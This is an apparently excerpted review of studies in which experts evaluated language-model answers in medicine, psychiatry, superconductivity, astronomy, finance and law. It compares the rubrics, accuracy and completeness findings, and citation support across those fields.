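People who don't use a chatbot may still read a language model's medical advice at the top of a Google search. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026. An AI Overview, a summary written by Google's model Gemini, appeared for 96.4% of them. GPT-4.1 then graded 3,474 overviews against 41,180 of the physicians' criteria. (On a sample of physicians' verdicts, it agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with each other.)

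| Dimension | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Communication quality | 64.7% |
| Accuracy | 54.2% |
| Instruction following | 32.4% |
| Context awareness | 32.3% |
| Completeness | 21.6% |
| All criteria | 38.2% |

The overviews' 54% accuracy score reflects omissions as well as errors, because HealthBench's accuracy criteria include correct facts that an answer should mention. The score is therefore not the share of statements that were true. Of the lost accuracy points, 89% came from missing content and 11% from stated errors. At that rate, errors account for about 5 of the 46 percentage points the overviews lost. Most of the rest would count as incompleteness under a stricter definition of accuracy.

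However, the errors could be harmful. For 2,065 questions, physicians had written a criterion against a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. One example is advice to check a patient's blood levels every two weeks when the drug can become toxic within days.

HealthBench also has a general criterion that an answer should contain no factual errors, and 93.4% of the 861 overviews graded on it passed. But among those that passed and also had a specific claim to avoid, 28% made such a claim. A grader evidently finds a dangerous error more easily when a physician has described it in advance. The same pattern holds for the clinical content as a whole, where the overviews met 91% of the general criteria that physicians had agreed on but only 43% of the question-specific ones.

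This difference affects comparisons between easy and hard questions. Overviews scored 76.7% for accuracy and completeness together on questions with two or three criteria, compared with 35.7% on questions with eight or more. Difficulty may not explain the whole decline, because more than half of the criteria for the first group were general, compared with 9% for the second.

On 413 questions about emergencies, 94.9% of the overviews recommended care with the right urgency. But a short summary can get one vital instruction right and still omit most of what a physician would add.

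Format partly explains the completeness score. The overviews averaged 283 words, somewhat shorter than the chatbot answers HealthBench was designed for, and Google's users mostly type shorter questions than those in HealthBench. But longer overviews scored only slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.14), and the main results were similar when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at questions of up to 44 words.

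Overviews with citations scored about the same as those without any, so a reader can't use the presence of a citation to decide which overviews to trust. After correcting for the errors of their automatic checker, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate or complete than others. Gemini may draw much of the content from its training and add sources afterwards, although the results can't confirm this.

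### Psychiatrists who preferred the less complete answers

Experts who choose between whole answers may have different priorities from those who list required points. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, tested MIND, a model they had built to answer patients' questions about psychiatric drugs using seven trusted sources. They wrote 50 questions about the antidepressant escitalopram and asked for answers in plain language of under 100 words. MIND gave no answer to 12. For the other 38, ten psychiatrists compared its answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which.

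| Psychiatrists' verdict | MIND | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| Complete | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| Safe | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| Preferred | 42.4% | 57.6% |

ChatGPT's answers averaged 45 words and MIND's 84. The psychiatrists considered the shorter answers clearly less complete but still preferred them more often. Similarly, the psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study often favoured short answers in plain words. ChatGPT's answers were also easier to read, at about a ninth-grade level compared with an eleventh-grade level for MIND's. The experiment can't show whether brevity, vocabulary or something else explains the preference.

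Hish and colleagues suggest that accuracy and completeness may conflict, because every added detail gives an expert something else to object to. A psychiatrist would find little to dispute in an answer that mentions only that escitalopram can cause nausea. If the answer also lists rare side effects and their frequencies, one doubtful figure may be enough for the psychiatrist not to rate it "accurate". Rating each statement separately would show whether the longer answers had a higher rate of errors or just more statements.

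The overall preference for ChatGPT (57.6%) came from the four psychiatrists with less than five years of experience, who chose it 71.7% of the time. The other six chose it about 48% of the time. Hish and colleagues' significance test overstates the certainty of the overall preference because it treats all 380 choices as independent, although each psychiatrist made 38 of them. The psychiatrists also agreed very little in their ratings (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1).

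Using a rubric of six dimensions, an automatic grader ranked MIND, Hish and colleagues' model, above ChatGPT on all six, including accuracy and clarity. Psychiatrists judged MIND's answers better only in completeness and more often preferred ChatGPT's. A developer who relied on the automatic scores alone would have missed that preference.

The comparison also favors MIND by excluding the 12 questions it couldn't answer, many of which were about interactions with other drugs. Hish and colleagues argue that a clinician should handle such questions anyway. That is reasonable, but a patient who gets no answer may ask a different chatbot.

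### Superconductivity

Experts in physics often disagree about the right answer. For example, they have known since 1986 that some ceramics made of copper, oxygen and other elements conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, but they still don't agree on why. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on these materials because a newcomer can hardly tell from the thousands of papers about them which early claims later work overturned.

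Twelve experts wrote 67 questions. Guo and colleagues also collected the papers cited in 15 review articles, added some newer ones, and kept the 1,726 that report experiments. Four of the six systems they tested searched the web: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini. The other two answered from the curated library. One was Google's NotebookLM, and the other was a custom program that could also retrieve figures. Nine experts rated the answers as bad (0), OK (1) or good (2) without knowing which system had written them. They used four dimensions:

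- Balance means presenting several views where physicists disagree.
- Comprehensiveness means not leaving out any known experimental facts.
- Succinctness means being brief and clear, without rambling or repetition.
- Evidence means relying on trustworthy experiments and citing them.

Two experts also rated the images that Perplexity and the custom program supplied. The rubric has no separate score for accuracy, so a false statement would be recorded only if it lowered another score or the experts mentioned it in their comments.

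NotebookLM scored higher than the four web-based systems on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence, but only slightly higher on succinctness. The custom program's text scored lower than NotebookLM's. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the program's simpler method of finding passages. All the answers date from December 2024, so the scores don't describe current systems, but other fields could use the same method to test those systems.

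Guo and colleagues conclude that a curated library improves answers. The case is strongest for the evidence that answers cite, because the web-based systems often relied on popular articles or unreviewed papers. The case is weaker for balance, because NotebookLM's instructions asked it to summarize the major points of view, with numerical results for each. A web-based system with the same instructions might also have produced more balanced answers. The experts found NotebookLM's presentation of competing views excessive at times, although they thought it could alert students to how unsettled the field is.

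One question asked for the evidence that these materials have a quantum critical point, a transition between two states of matter at absolute zero. The experts expected ten lines of evidence, such as a peak in the specific heat at low temperatures. Even the best answers included only a few of them. The question also asked for a concise answer, but the experts' own list was just ten short phrases, so a concise answer could have included many more.

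The library contained papers on the missing points, but NotebookLM overlooked some of them because they never mention quantum critical points by name. A physicist would recognize that a measurement is relevant, whereas the systems mostly searched for similar wording. In this case the answers were incomplete because they lacked depth, since a system that doesn't connect two experiments can't include the second one.

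The experts found other faults that only a specialist would notice. Some answers cited early evidence for one form of electron pairing without mentioning later work, also in the library, that had revised it. Others presented speculation as accepted fact in an authoritative tone. All six systems gave satisfactory answers to questions that called for a number, such as the composition at which one material's electronic structure changes, so a benchmark made up of such questions would have shown little difference between the systems.

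Physicists also want to see the data. An expert asked how large the magnetic vortices in these materials are would point to a well-known image that shows them about 100 ångströms (a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre) across. Neither of the systems that could supply images found it. The custom program chose figures mainly by their captions and couldn't interpret the figures themselves.

### Astronomy

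The experts in Guo and colleagues' study agreed on their dimensions before they saw the answers. Hyk and colleagues instead gave astronomers a chatbot and observed what they asked and what they complained about. The chatbot ran in a chat channel at the Space Telescope Science Institute in the United States for four weeks in 2024. It searched 300,000 astronomy papers and used GPT-4o to write its answers. Thirty-five people sent it 368 queries, and the researchers interviewed 11 of them.

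A third of the queries asked for a specific fact, such as the most massive known spiral galaxy. Another 21% asked for a summary, a comparison or speculation, such as which subfields are most likely to produce discoveries. Others asked for papers on a topic or tried to trick the bot, as when one astronomer tested whether it would treat an April Fools' article in its collection as real research.

Hyk and colleagues derived five criteria from the interviews:

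- General correctness, including the quality of citations.
- Hedging, which covers both how confident an answer sounds and whether the bot explains a refusal.
- Specificity and clarity.
- Correct interpretation of the question.
- Broader impact, such as whether the bot saves time or leads to better research.

Some interviewees criticised accurate answers for not being specific. One said that such an answer "doesn't really tell you anything", and others called them generic. The astronomers hardly commented on style, though a few thought the bot wrote well enough that style didn't matter.

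Eight of the 11 spoke about confidence or refusals. Two thought overconfidence was a particular problem in research, where students have to learn that questions rarely have clear-cut answers. But they were also annoyed when the bot declined to answer without saying whether the question was off topic or the information was missing from its papers. An astronomer who knows the information is missing can, for example, look elsewhere.

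Nine of the 11 people had tested the bot on things they already knew. This is a good way to check accuracy, but someone who knows the answer can't easily tell whether the bot's reply would have helped them if they hadn't known. Three had tried it on real tasks, such as looking up an unfamiliar concept from a discussion group. Their experience is better evidence of usefulness, but three people is a very small sample.

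To turn the criteria into a benchmark, seven astronomers wrote reference answers to 40 of the queries, spending about half an hour on each. GPT-4o-mini then scored how closely the bot's original answers matched them, and these scores correlated strongly (0.82) with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. All the scored answers came from one bot, so the result doesn't show that the benchmark can rank different systems. Hyk and colleagues point out that a developer also can't tell from a single closeness score whether an answer was wrong, vague or overconfident. They don't think any fixed set of questions can measure broader impact, so they recommend studies with users for that.

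### Finance and law

PRBench is the closest counterpart to HealthBench in finance and law. Akyürek and colleagues had professionals write more than 19,000 criteria for it. In the first tests, in late 2025, the best of 20 models scored 0.39 on the hardest finance questions and 0.37 on the hardest law questions. Like those in HealthBench Hard, these questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the scores don't measure how well models handle a typical question. An independent check of the criteria supports the rubrics, but it didn't test the scores, which also depend on the grading model.

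The models' common faults included wrong judgments, incomplete reasoning and failure to show how they reached a conclusion. The last fault matters more to an accountant than to most patients, because a client may have to defend a figure to an auditor or tax office, and a correct total is of little use without its calculation. Models with similar overall scores also differed considerably on particular dimensions, so a law firm and a bank could reasonably choose different ones.

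In law, procedural correctness should be rated separately. An answer might explain a tenant's rights correctly but send the tenant to the wrong court or omit the deadline for a claim, and a rater who checked only the explanation of rights would miss these errors.

In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, praises the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions and turning gaps in the material into concrete proposals for a draft. His praise suggests that a legal tool should do more than admit that information is missing, because the lawyer still has a document to finish. However, a customer's endorsement in a product announcement isn't evidence that the model reliably does what he describes.

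Ratings by people outside the profession are less informative. In Mohsin's study of answers about financial reports, the raters were engineers and language specialists who hardly agreed with each other, so their scores are weak evidence of what investors or accountants want.

### How the fields compare

The table shows where each quality appears in the four sets of criteria:

| Quality | Medicine (HealthBench) | Superconductivity | Astronomy | Finance and law (PRBench) |
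|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | own dimension | not scored separately | part of general correctness | own dimension |
| Completeness | own dimension | own dimension | not named | through the list of criteria |
| Uncertainty | part of accuracy | partly covered by balance | own criterion | own dimension |
| Conciseness | no own dimension | own dimension | not named | no own dimension |
| Sources | no own dimension | own dimension | part of general correctness | no own dimension |
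| Peculiar to the field | urgent referral | competing theories, relevant figures | explained refusals | legal procedure |

How an answer handles uncertainty is the only quality besides accuracy that experts in every field raised in some form, but their needs differ. A physicist wants to know which theories compete and what supports each one. A patient with chest pain needs clear advice to call an ambulance, even though the diagnosis is uncertain. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists both explaining uncertainty and helping people understand when to seek care among the signs of progress in health. An evaluator who only counted words such as "may" and "possibly" would reward the wrong answer in one field or the other.

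Researchers care more about sources than the physicians who wrote HealthBench did. None of the three sea ice answers cites anything, so Guo and colleagues' experts would probably give all three, including B, a 0 for evidence, though a pupil would hardly notice the missing citations. The fourteen clinicians in Zhao and colleagues' study, unlike the HealthBench physicians, required a named source, which shows that such differences depend on the purpose of an answer as well as on the field.

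Only the physicists scored brevity separately, but there are signs that other experts value it too. OpenAI corrects its medical scores for length, and the psychiatrists often chose the shorter answer.

Omissions were the main weakness wherever researchers compared answers with a list of expected points. They explain most of the lost points in the AI Overviews, DR. INFO's lowest score and the short lists of evidence for a quantum critical point. This is partly an effect of the method, because experts asked to list everything that belongs in a perfect answer tend to list more than they would write themselves. The physicians' own score of 43.7 suggests that they don't expect all of it in practice. But the method doesn't explain NotebookLM's omissions, which resulted from its failure to recognize connections.

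A general benchmark with the same criteria for every field could measure clarity, repetition and whether an answer addresses the question. It would miss much of what the specialists noticed, such as a referral that came too late in the text, evidence that later experiments had overturned, or a filing sent to the wrong court. Among the AI Overviews for which physicians had named a specific error, more than a quarter of those that passed the general check for errors still contained the named error.

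Even a benchmark for one field depends on which specialists build it. The least experienced psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT by a wide margin, and the astronomers who had finished their doctorates more recently rated the bot's answers significantly higher. Neither study had enough participants to explain the difference. It could reflect familiarity with chatbots, different communication habits, or the kinds of questions that younger astronomers asked. Until larger studies explain it, a panel should include people at different career stages, and researchers should report each group's scores.
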